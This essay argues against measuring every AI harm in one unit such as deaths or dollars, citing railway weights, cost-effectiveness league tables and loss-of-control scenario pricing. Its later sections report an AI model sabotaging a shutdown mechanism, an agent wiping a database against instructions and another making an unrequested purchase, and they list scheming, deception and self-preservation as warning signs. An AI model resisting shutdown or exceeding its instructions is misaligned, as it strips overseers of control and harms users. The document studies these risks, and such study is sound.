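# Incommensurable harms and the case against a single AI risk metric

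## What a risk metric does and what it means for harms to be incommensurable

A risk metric is a number or scale for the size of a risk. Most metrics combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Aviation authorities, nuclear regulators and railway companies have used them for decades, and people who want to limit the dangers of artificial intelligence have borrowed the idea. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks from their models would be intolerable (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024).

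AI could do very different kinds of harm. A model might help someone build a weapon that kills thousands. It might help a government spy on its critics, or weaken the courts and newspapers that keep that government in check. It might also end up outside human control. Some people who set limits on AI risk want to measure all these harms in one unit, such as expected deaths or dollars. Others think that some of these harms are incommensurable with deaths and money, meaning that no common unit exists for them. Much of the disagreement comes from people using "incommensurable" and similar words to mean different things.

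### Risk, thresholds and proxies

Koessler and colleagues define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the same definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that drew on more than 100 experts. The definition also has legal force in the European Union through the AI Act, whose list of terms the European Commission reproduces on its *Article 3* page.

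The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them, which gives an expected harm. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people comes to one expected death, the same as an accident that is certain to kill one person. Someone who thinks the rare disaster is worse than the steady toll can draw a curve instead, with the number of deaths on one axis and the yearly frequency of accidents at least that deadly on the other. Koessler and colleagues think that regulators mostly do something like this, at least for deaths, instead of relying on a single expected value. So a person can count every harm in deaths without reducing the risk to one number.

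A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm that people will accept. US aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

Instead of risk thresholds, AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer must add safeguards. Ability is easier to test than risk, but it is only a proxy for it. If a model can explain how to make a toxin, whether anyone dies also depends on how many people want to make one, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies work out risk thresholds, use them to help set capability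 thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that capability tests suit some harms badly. For example, such tests reveal little about how a bank's or police force's use of a model affects people's rights.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 0% for setting a risk tolerance for every risk as a numerical severity multiplied by a numerical probability. The framework describes severe harm as thousands of people dead or injured or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it gives no probability for any specific risk. It also doesn't state how much damage would be as bad as one death.

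### Adding unlike harms together

A single metric has to fill that gap with a number. For each harm, someone multiplies its probability by its severity and then by a weight, and adds up the results:

total risk = (p₁ × s₁ × w₁) + (p₂ × s₂ × w₂) + …

Here p is the chance of the harm in a year, s is its size in a suitable unit (deaths, injuries, dollars), and w is its weight, the number of common units that one death, injury or dollar is worth. Converting different things into amounts of one unit is called commensuration, and here the weights alone do the conversion.

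In a working example from Britain's railways, the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB) published a unit in which one death equals 10 major injuries or 200 of the more serious minor injuries. The unit is based on the injury reporting rules of 1995. A year with 2 deaths, 30 major injuries and 400 such minor injuries scores 2 + 3 + 2 = 7. The scale also covers psychological harm, with 200 serious cases of shock or trauma equal to one death.

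The industry chose these weights and has revised them. According to RSSB's *Evaluating Safety through Fatalities Weighted Injuries* (2021), the categories and weights changed on 21 January 2021, mainly to match newer reporting rules. Two years with identical injuries could therefore get different totals if one fell before that date and the other after. The rail regulator, ORR, uses the index for past harm and relies on models built from historical data to estimate the chance of future accidents. Those models draw on the railways' long record, and no such record exists for the worst AI harms.

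### Two release plans and a missing weight

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company can release a model in two ways. Plan A brings 10 expected deaths a year and a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a loss-of-control event. Plan B brings 4 expected deaths a year and a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of such an event. Perhaps the model works with less supervision under plan B, so it catches more medical mistakes but is harder to shut down. A loss-of-control event, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, is one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

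Let W be the number of deaths that one such event counts as. Plan A then scores 10 + W/100,000 and plan B scores 4 + W/10,000. Plan A has the lower total when

10 + 0.00001W < 4 + 0.0001W

which simplifies to 6 < 0.00009W, so W has to be above about 66,667.

| W (deaths that one event counts as) | Plan A total | Plan B total | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.01 | 4.1 | B |
| 10,000 | 10.1 | 5 | B |
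| 66,667 | 10.67 | 10.67 | about equal |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 104 | A |
| 8,000,000,000 | 80,010 | 800,004 | A |

The last row treats the event as roughly as bad as the death of everyone alive. But W can also reflect harms other than deaths. Someone who thinks it would be terrible for humanity to permanently lose control, even if nobody died, will choose a W well above the number of deaths they expect. The choice between the plans depends on W, which nobody has measured.

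The break-even value of W also depends on the probabilities, because it is the difference in deaths divided by the difference in the chances of losing control. If both chances were ten times smaller, W would have to exceed about 666,667 for plan A to come out ahead. A real company would also be unsure of those chances.

Officials often face a milder version of this problem. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein 2014) describes an American rule that requires rear-view cameras in new cars. The Department of Transportation put the cost of the rule at $546 million to $620 million and the benefits it could price at $265 million to $396 million. It went ahead anyway, citing benefits it had not priced: protecting very small children, sparing some parents the anguish of having killed their own child, and helping disabled and old people, who have more trouble getting out of the way. Cass Sunstein,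 a legal scholar who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, advises asking how large the unpriced benefits would have to be for the rule to be worth it. Here the answer was at least $200 million or so on most assumptions, and a person can often judge whether the benefits reach that level without knowing exactly what they are worth.

The same goes for W. Anyone confident that it exceeds a million can choose plan A without a more precise estimate. Where analysts can find neither bounds nor a similar case that already has a value, Sunstein thinks they should state the condition (plan A if W is above 66,667) and identify the missing information.

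### Five different claims about a harm

This method works only if there is some W that can fall above or below the line. People who object to a single metric may be denying that such a W exists, or they may be making a much weaker claim. Words like "unquantifiable" and "incommensurable" are used for at least five different claims.

A harm may be hard to measure. For example, nobody knows how many votes AI-written propaganda has changed, though there is presumably an answer. Sunstein treats this as a lack of knowledge, and as a matter of degree, since even confident official figures rest on estimates. If loss of control is like this, W has a true value, and better evidence would narrow the range of estimates.

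Two harms are incommensurable when they have no common unit. For example, no number of deaths measures how bad it is when a hiring system rejects people for their race. The philosopher Ruth Chang recommends this sense of the word in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) and traces it to the Pythagoreans, who discovered that the side and the diagonal of a square are not in a ratio of whole numbers. Incommensurable values lack a shared scale with units, like a yardstick. A yardstick also has a true zero, which is why a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick, whereas 20°F is not twice as hot as 10°F. Weighting harms requires this kind of scale, because a weight amounts to a claim that one harm is so many times as bad as another.

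Chang distinguishes a weak form of incommensurability, in which no single unit covers all values, from a strong form, in which no two values share a unit. A critic of the single AI metric needs to establish only the weak form. Deaths and broken legs may well fit on one scale, as they do in railway safety, even if deaths and democratic erosion (the gradual weakening of elections, courts and a free press) do not.

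Two harms may be impossible to rank. Perhaps a release that weakens the courts is neither worse nor better than a release that costs fifty lives, and the two aren't equally bad either. Philosophers call such harms incomparable, which is a stronger claim than saying they lack a common unit. The diagonal of a square is longer than its side, though no unit measures both in whole numbers. Similarly, almost anyone would call the permanent end of a country's elections worse than an hour's chatbot outage, without knowing how many outages would be equally bad. Chang adds that things are comparable or incomparable only in some respect, so two release plans might be impossible to rank for justice but easy to rank for cost. Chang has also proposed a relation called parity, for things that are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal.

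Writers draw the line between "incommensurable" and "incomparable" in different places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* entry calls two things incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good, which is a much stronger condition than lacking a common unit. Chang's usage is more useful for AI risk because it separates two problems with different consequences. Without a common unit, a weighted sum of harms goes wrong, but a company might still have good reason to prefer plan A. If the plans are incomparable in every respect that matters, the company can't rank them either.

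One harm may always take priority over another, so that any cut in the chance of permanently losing control of AI, however small, outweighs any number of ordinary deaths. Philosophers call this lexical priority because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. On this view, plan A is better than plan B, and would still be better if it caused ten million deaths a year and plan B caused four. A harm with lexical priority can therefore be compared with other harms, because it always ranks above them.

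Finally, inflicting a harm may be forbidden altogether. For example, a police force must not use AI to track people because of their religion, even if doing so would prevent more such tracking elsewhere. Philosophers call this kind of prohibition a side constraint. It differs from ranking a harm as the worst, because someone who merely ranked religious tracking as the worst harm would accept one case of it to prevent two, which the side constraint forbids.

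People easily move from one of these claims to another, and Chang thinks the move from "no unit" to "no ranking" helps explain why philosophers use one word for both. The AI literature has a similar ambiguity. When Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis struggles with "non-quantifiable harms", they could mean harms with poor data or harms with no common unit, and more data would help only in the first case. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, as given on the European Commission page, is no clearer. It lists deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious damage to property or the environment, without weights. Lawmakers could have written that list because they thought these harms incommensurable, or because they believed in a common unit but didn't need it for a reporting rule.

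There are four main positions against a single AI risk metric. The first is that some values have no common scale, so any figure for W misdescribes what it stands for. The second is that preventing irreversible catastrophe comes before every other aim. The third is that rights limit what companies and governments may do to people, and nobody should treat them as quantities to add up. The fourth is that each kind of harm should have its own limit, so that a company can't make up for a higher chance of losing control of AI by causing fewer deaths.

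## The case for measuring every harm in one unit

People who want one unit for AI harms usually start with the problem of dividing a budget. A company has limited money and staff time for safety, and has to divide them between, for example, keeping a model from helping with bioweapons and keeping it from helping with cyberattacks. If the company measures those two dangers in different ways, they argue, nobody can tell whether the division makes sense.

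### Consistent limits

Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds because they make different harms comparable. A company that states its limits in expected deaths, or in dollars of damage, can hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same limit. Capability thresholds don't allow that comparison. One might describe how well a model works autonomously and another how well it persuades people, and the company could unknowingly set them at levels where one risk is fifty times the other.

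Suppose, with invented figures, that a company adds safeguards against bioweapons once a model would cause 1 expected death a year, but adds safeguards against cyberattacks only at 50. Another $1 million might then prevent 0.1 deaths a year if spent on biology and 5 if spent on cyber defence. Moving $1 million from biology to cyber defence would therefore save about five more lives a year at no extra cost. The company should keep moving money until the last million does equal good in both places, and it can find that point only if it measures the good in the same unit.

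Older industries aren't consistent either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the limits that different authorities place on accidents that kill 1,000 people. A yearly chance of 1 in a million is acceptable under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, while a chance a thousand times lower, 1 in a billion, is unacceptable under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels. Some of this gap may be reasonable because the activities and their benefits differ, but probably not all of it.

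American rules for rocket launches show what a shared unit allows. Regulators used to limit the risks from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast separately, each to 30 in a million. In 2016 they replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total is about the same, but a launch company with almost no toxic risk can now accept a little more risk from debris.

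The harms from debris, gas and blast are easy to add up because they are all harms to people's bodies. Koessler and colleagues suggest sorting AI risks by type of harm, such as deaths, injuries and economic damage. They would start with the types that are easy to measure, provided that companies don't neglect discrimination, disinformation and social disruption while someone develops metrics for them. Their argument supports one unit for all deaths, whatever their cause, and another for all financial losses. An advocate of a single unit has to add that the harms compete for the same money. A dollar spent on preventing fraud can't also be spent on preventing deaths, so a company that funds both has in effect chosen an exchange rate between them.

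Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could spend consistently by estimating its risks without setting any thresholds. But a threshold commits the company to a limit before it sees the estimate, so it can't so easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is fine. The company may still be tempted to shade the estimate downwards. To counter this, Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and having different people estimate each stage of an attack.

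Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) favor something closer to a single number in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They define risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI, and they think developers should eventually state it as probability multiplied by severity, per unit of time. Until estimates improve, a developer can set a maximum probability for a described scenario, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

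The developer then turns the tolerance into requirements for two things it can measure: how dangerous the model is, judged by its performance on test tasks, and how well the safeguards work. Given any two of the tolerance, the danger and the safeguards' effectiveness, it can calculate the third. If the tolerance is 1 expected death a year, and a model with a given test score would cause 20 a year without safeguards, the safeguards must prevent 95% of those deaths. A developer that can't reach 95% must pause development until it can.

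Campos and colleagues also note that developers who don't state a risk tolerance still have one, implied by their choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't work out what it is. This is probably the best reason to write down a number, even a poor one. But their framework allows a limit in economic damage for cyber risks and a limit in casualties for biological risks, and it gives no rate for converting one into the other.

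### Lives lost to inconsistent spending

The best-known evidence that inconsistency leads to more deaths comes from American health and safety policy in the 1990s. Tammy Tengs, John Graham of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, and several colleagues gathered published economic analyses of measures that reduce the chance of an early death, from vaccinations to asbestos bans. For each measure, they divided the net cost by the years of life it saves, adjusting the published figures where they could to make them comparable.

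*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995) compares the cost of 587 measures per year of life saved. Some save more money than they cost, and others cost more than $10 billion for each year of life saved. The median is $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries, and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances, which is nearly 150 times the medical figure.

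Tengs and Graham then asked what would happen if the country spent the same money differently. For the 185 measures with national data, experts told them what share of the people who could benefit already received each one. They used this to estimate current spending and benefits, then compared the result with the best possible use of the same money, which is to fund the measure with the lowest cost per year of life saved first, then the next, until the money runs out.

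Tengs summarised the findings in a 1997 report for the National Center for Policy Analysis, a think tank. The 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. The same money could have saved 1,230,000 years. In their 1996 chapter, Tengs and Graham expressed the gain as 60,200 more lives a year. Alternatively, the country could have saved as many lives as before for $31.1 billion less. That reduction is larger than the $21.4 billion spent, presumably because some measures, such as advising pregnant women to stop smoking, save several times what they cost.

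Tengs illustrates the method with ten measures that together cost $210 million a year and save 7,645 years of life. Someone could spend the same $210 million in several sensible-sounding ways:

| Which measures get money first | Years of life saved per year |
|---|---|
| Current pattern | 7,645 |
| Those that save the most years of life | 8,357 |
| Those with the lowest total cost | 8,367 |
| Those that reach the most people | 8,999 |
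| Those with the lowest cost per year of life | 9,325 |

Screening black newborns for sickle cell disease costs $236 per year of life saved, while limiting radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants costs $5.4 million per year of life saved. In the mid-1990s, about a fifth of black newborns went unscreened. Moving $45,000 a year from the emissions limit to screening would cover those newborns and add 192 years of life. By these figures, the plants' workers and neighbours would lose about three days of life in total.

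### Heinzerling's reply

In 1998, Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, criticised an earlier league table of 44 regulations. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, addressed the work of Tengs and Graham. By then Graham headed the White House office that reviews federal regulations and had told Congress that the existing pattern of spending amounted to "statistical murder".

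Heinzerling's most damaging point is that nobody was spending some of the money, so it couldn't have been moved to sickle cell screening. Of the 185 measures, 90 were environmental, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had put only 11 of those into effect. Yet Tengs said the team had assumed zero implementation for only 20 measures in the whole study. So the team must have counted at least 59 rules that never took effect as though firms were at least partly following and paying for them. Tengs replied that experts the team interviewed had said firms might follow some of these rules anyway. Heinzerling thinks it implausible that firms would volunteer for measures this expensive, and Tengs and Graham didn't answer her requests for the list of what they had counted.

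She also found duplicates in the 1995 list. Controls on arsenic from glass plants appear twice, at $2.3 million and at $51 million per year of life, because two analysts had estimated the same thing. The most expensive entry, controlling chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life, is a rule that no agency had proposed.

These errors probably make the figure of 60,200 lives too high, and without the list nobody can say by how much. They don't explain the whole result, though. Tengs's report puts the cost of the government regulations she counted as implemented at $4.11 billion a year. If all the doubtful rules fall within that sum, they account for less than a fifth of the $21.4 billion. More than half of the lives that Tengs and Graham expected to save were in medicine, and the gap between sickle cell screening at $236 per year of life and heart transplants at $158,000 doesn't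 depend on any rule that never took effect. The evidence that health spending is inconsistent is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that regulators were killing 60,000 Americans a year is weak. Tengs herself objected to reading the study as a verdict on the EPA, since less than 2% of the gains could have come from moving money around within the agency.

Heinzerling's remaining objections are to the unit. Counting only years of life leaves out the nonfatal illnesses and ecosystem damage that toxic chemicals cause. Cancer is often the only fatal effect analysts can quantify, so other deaths are left out too. Counting years also makes an old person's life worth less than a young person's. Tengs and Graham also discounted future years at 5%, so if a measure saves a 35-year-old, the last of the 42 years gained counts as about an eighth of a year. Heinzerling observes that at that rate, the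 deaths of a billion people 500 years from now matter less than one death today.

A defender of the single unit can answer that analysts are free to count lives instead of years, lower the discount rate or add a term for illness. This is a good answer to the complaint about discounting, and anyone applying the method to human extinction should adopt it. It works less well for benefits that nobody has quantified. An intervention whose benefits lie mostly outside the unit will always look like poor value, and the toxin controls that ranked last in 1995 are interventions of this kind.

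### Cost-benefit analysis as a decision procedure

Tengs and Graham compared ways of buying the same thing, so they never had to say what a year of life is worth. Cost-benefit analysis, which adds up all the gains and losses from a choice, usually in money, does need such a figure. The usual one is the value of a statistical life, which analysts derive from what people will pay to reduce their chance of death by a small amount (Graham and Vaupel 1981). If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. This figure is a price for small risks spread over many people, not the amount a particular person would accept in return for being killed. An older, cruder method values a life by the earnings the dead person would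 have brought in, which makes a pensioner's life nearly worthless. Of the 24 studies that Graham and Vaupel found putting a dollar value on lives, 15 used this method.

Some critics think even the newer method assumes that lives and money are the same kind of thing. In *New Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2006), the legal scholars Matthew Adler and Eric Posner argue that it doesn't have to. They separate what makes a policy right from how officials should choose one. A judge can follow the rules of evidence without believing that truth consists in following them. The rules are a procedure that fallible people can apply and others can check, and that tends to reach the truth more often than the alternatives. Adler and Posner defend cost-benefit analysis in the same way, as a rough method for finding out which policies make people better off overall.

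Adler and Posner also hold that rights and the fair distribution of benefits matter morally, in addition to overall well-being, and that a government can weigh them separately. They don't think willingness to pay is a perfect guide to well-being. A rich person will pay more than a poor person for the same benefit, and people sometimes want things out of ignorance or spite, so analysts should sometimes correct the raw figures. Unless a real agency could follow another procedure that does better, they think these flaws are a reason to improve the method rather than drop it.

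Cass Sunstein argued in a 1994 article that people value things in different ways and that forcing them onto a single scale distorts them, but he later defended cost-benefit analysis, largely on psychological grounds. People worry most about dangers that come vividly to mind, pay too little attention to probabilities, and overlook the new risks that a safety measure creates. An official who has to list a rule's consequences and estimate their size is less likely to make these mistakes. People who disagree about the foundations of ethics can still agree to look at such a list. Sunstein wants officials to report what they can't price next to what they can, as the Department of Transportation did with its rule on rear-view cameras.

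So a person can believe that no number of deaths measures the loss of human control and still want a company to put a figure on W, the number of deaths that one such event counts as. The figure would be a tool for making decisions. This seems right, but the defence depends on the figure being roughly accurate. In the camera case, officials could judge whether the unpriced benefits were large enough, but reasonable people might put W at ten thousand or at several billion, and those figures would lead to different release plans. A procedure that allows such a wide range constrains the person using it much less.

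### Pricing the risks of AI

Several people have now applied the method to AI. In an October 2025 report, the research institute RAND worked backwards, as Sunstein recommends, from the cost of preventing or responding to AI risks to what must be true for the benefits to justify that cost. Others have tried to calculate the answer directly.

The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), considers a technology that makes everyone richer and might kill everyone. In an example from the simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance each year of human extinction. People decide how many years to run it, then stop and keep what they have gained. One more year of AI gives them 10% more to consume in every later year, at the price of a 1% chance that there are no later years. So another year is worthwhile as long as

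10% × (a year's consumption) > 1% × (the value of a year of life)

or, in other words, as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Jones puts the ratio today at about six, using estimates of the value of a statistical life. It rises as people get richer, because additional consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

The result then depends on how fast the ratio rises. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the ratio doesn't reach ten until people are about 55 times richer. That takes 40 years, and by then the chance of extinction has reached about one in three. If each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before, the ratio reaches ten after four and a half years, when people are about 57% richer and the chance of extinction is about 4%. The two cases assume the same facts about AI and differ only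 in how much good it does people to become very rich, which economists disagree about.

Jones also finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI would lengthen lives as well as raise incomes, since they would then be trading lives for lives. Jones assumes the levels of growth and risk in these models rather than forecasting them. Extinction is also the only disaster the models include, so a future in which people are alive and rich but no longer in charge would count as a success.

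Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, counts in years of life instead of consumption. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is about when to build AI that far exceeds human ability. Bostrom compares the project to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, because everyone alive today will die of something. If people now have about 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Building it would raise life expectancy as long as

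(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

where p is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any p below about 97%.

Even if superintelligence is worth building, it may be better to wait, because the chance that it kills everyone may fall in the meantime. About 60 million people die each year, around 0.7% of everyone alive. In a simple model that ignores the quality of the extra years, waiting another year is worthwhile if safety research in that year cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Bostrom's fuller models account for quality of life, discounting and people who care less about their thousandth year than their fiftieth. In many of them, the best plan is to move quickly until the system is nearly ready, then pause briefly before full deployment.

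Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive. Someone who did the same arithmetic but also counted the generations that extinction would prevent would favor a delay of decades if it made those generations safer. People who agree to measure harm in years of life can therefore still disagree about whose years to count.

Jones and Bostrom both have to assume their probabilities. Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Ezell and colleagues (2025), argues in *Dark Speculation* that analysts can't even list the catastrophes that might happen, partly because they expect future disasters to resemble past ones. A catastrophe missing from the list gets no probability and no cost. They propose having people invent and refine detailed disaster scenarios, then having insurance professionals estimate the losses.

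The US government already does something similar for terrorism. Congress created an insurance programme after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the Treasury has asked insurers for data every year since 2016. Officials describe a hypothetical attack, and each insurer estimates what it would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. Replies have been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond. Estimated losses in one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, were more than $240 billion. The whole insurance programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

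Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the Treasury to do the same for AI disasters, such as a financial meltdown or a collapse of infrastructure. They expect this to calm some fears as well as raise others, since underwriters have money at stake and give little weight to implausible stories. They admit that the approach may not transfer easily, because each request covers one specific event, whereas an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others. The programme might have to grow until it looked little like the original.

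Private insurers are retreating from AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policies to help a market for AI insurance develop. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors before its share offering that its cover might fall short of the harm an AI incident could cause. A government exercise could give insurers better figures for the size of such losses. Those figures would cover what insurance pays for, such as property damage and disability claims, but someone would still have to estimate how likely each disaster is to calculate expected losses.

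## Why loss of control and democratic erosion resist counting in deaths or money

Nobody can estimate the cost of losing control of AI, or of a country's courts and elections slowly weakening, the way an insurer can estimate the cost of a wrecked data centre. Loss of control and democratic erosion could both deprive people of something important while deaths fall and incomes rise.

### What counts as losing control

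Writers disagree about what loss of control is. The *International AI Safety Report* uses a strict definition, under which there must be no clear path to regaining control. The EU's Code of Practice, which explains how makers of general-purpose AI can comply with the AI Act, covers any case in which people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that the Code's wording, read literally, covers incidents that have already happened. A coding agent wiped a production database after its user told it not to change anything. OpenAI's Operator agent bought a product when the user only asked it to find the cheapest one. Neither case meets the strict definition, because people easily regained control. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include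 such small failures, since the Code is about risks that could significantly affect the EU market.

Other definitions differ in whose control matters and what has to go wrong. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) includes the damage in its definition, which is that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), a developer loses control when it can no longer reliably predict or steer its system, so a company that deliberately used AI to take over a government would still be in control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as setting goals and achieving them, so people can lose some of it to systems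 far less capable than a superintelligence. One policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date".

In a single metric, the definition of loss of control affects both the probability of an event and W, the number of deaths that one event counts as. On a literal reading of the Code, the chance of an event this year is 100%, and a typical event does little harm. On the strict definition, the chance is much lower, and W could be in the billions. A company that took its probability from one definition and its W from the other would get a meaningless total.

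Evidence about current models doesn't supply the probability either. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape control, such as deceiving people or copying itself to other computers. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence rather than the likelihood of the event. None of the studies closely matched real-world use, and researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically without taking unacceptable risks. The studies also cover only models released up to mid-2025, so the rating is of little use for judging newer ones.

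### Twelve scenarios with prices

Stix and colleagues tried to clear up confusion about the term "loss of control" by looking at the disasters people have in mind when they use it. For the *Loss of Control Playbook*, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four prominent definitions. They wanted to place each scenario on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is, once the harm has started, to stop both the AI and anything it has set off, such as an epidemic.

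One study used economic impact as a proxy for both the severity and the duration of a disaster, because research on blackouts, heatwaves and recessions suggests that worse and longer disasters usually cost more. Its chart shows only the 12 of 40 scenarios that were detailed enough for a cost estimate. The 28 it leaves out may include some of the worst outcomes.

The 12 remaining scenarios rarely gave enough detail to price persistence separately, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure on both axes. Every point therefore lies on the diagonal, and the second axis adds no information. The scale is logarithmic, running from 0 at $1 to 100 at $550 trillion. These are six of the scenarios, with their positions worked out from the published formula:

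| What happens | How Stix and colleagues priced it | Estimate | Position (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI hacks into financial systems and steals billions | Amount stolen in the story | $3 billion | 64 |
| An AI email helper makes people anxious and distrustful | Medical costs of extra anxiety disorders | $6.32 billion | 66 |
| AI-directed forces draw the US and China into conflict | Trade losses from a war over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
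| An AI helps terrorists release bioweapons worldwide | Cost of COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| An AI releases a virus that kills 25–35% of humanity | $50,000 per death | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Humanity goes extinct | Average of two estimates | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

They derive three degrees of loss of control from the chart. "Deviation" covers events that cost less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. The wiped database falls in this group, but none of the 12 scenarios does. "Bounded" loss of control, which covers eight scenarios, is very damaging and hard to contain, but people can eventually contain it. "Strict" loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent, and all four scenarios in this group end in human extinction.

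The three degrees are useful to a government planning for emergencies, because a wiped database and a pandemic call for very different responses. The prices are much less convincing. In the email story, much of the population comes to distrust other people over several years. To price this, Stix and colleagues assume that an additional 1% of American adults develop an anxiety disorder, then multiply those 2.74 million people by $2,305 a year in medical costs. The result covers the cost of treating some of the people affected but leaves out what it is like to live in a society where people no longer trust each other.

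The price of extinction is no more reliable. It is the average of the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, and an older estimate of $600 trillion that values each life at $50,000. At $10 million per life, the value of a statistical life in the earlier example, the deaths of 8 billion people would come to $80 quadrillion, about 150 times that average.

The biggest gap is a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of scope because it is too uncertain for their method. Their summary defines the strictest degree as extinction, although the main text gives extinction only as an example. Two of the four extinction scenarios come from arguments about disempowerment. The philosopher Leonard Dung, for instance, defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future, and thinks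 extinction is its most likely form. Stix and colleagues measured the harm of Dung's scenario as extinction, which left out the other forms.

They acknowledge that economic impact may be an imperfect proxy, and suggest that later researchers could measure health or well-being. They also list how to quantify disempowerment without extinction as an open question. Health and well-being measures might not answer it, though, because people could be healthy and content in a world they no longer control.

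### Warning levels based on behaviour

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) use no prices in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They list seven kinds of behaviour to watch for: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, competently pursuing the wrong goal, and drifting away from safe behaviour. The warning level depends on where these behaviours appear and how often.

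At level 0, nobody has observed any of the behaviours. At level 1, they appear only in research. At level 2, there are isolated incidents in real use, or the same behaviour appears in several studies. At level 3, there is a consistent pattern across different uses, or two of the behaviours occur in the same system. At level 4, incidents are widespread, three or more behaviours occur together, or the AI hides what it is doing, and people have suffered measurable harm. At level 5, controls have failed, corrections don't work, and harm is happening on a large scale.

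In one experiment, researchers at Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a task and tried to shut down its environment midway. The model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. On a dollar scale, this would count as zero, because nothing of value was at stake. On the warning scale, it counts towards level 1, and a similar incident in a working product would count towards level 2. The levels can therefore rise before anyone has been harmed, which is when a warning is most useful.

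However, the levels only give an order. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but the scale doesn't define how much worse, so nobody can multiply a level by a probability or add it to a number of deaths. The levels also mix the strength of the evidence with the size of the harm. A company choosing between two plans could use them as a reason to stop and investigate, but not to decide how many deaths to accept in return for a lower chance of losing control.

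Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also distinguish losing control *of* AI, when a system gets around its safeguards, from losing control *to* AI, when people gradually hand over decisions. They compare the second kind to the Soviet Union, where citizens ceded control over property and speech to a party, and the system later came to exist mainly to preserve itself. All seven warning signs concern how AI systems behave, so if every system did what its owner wanted, the warning level could stay at 0 while people kept handing over decisions.

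### Whether control matters in itself

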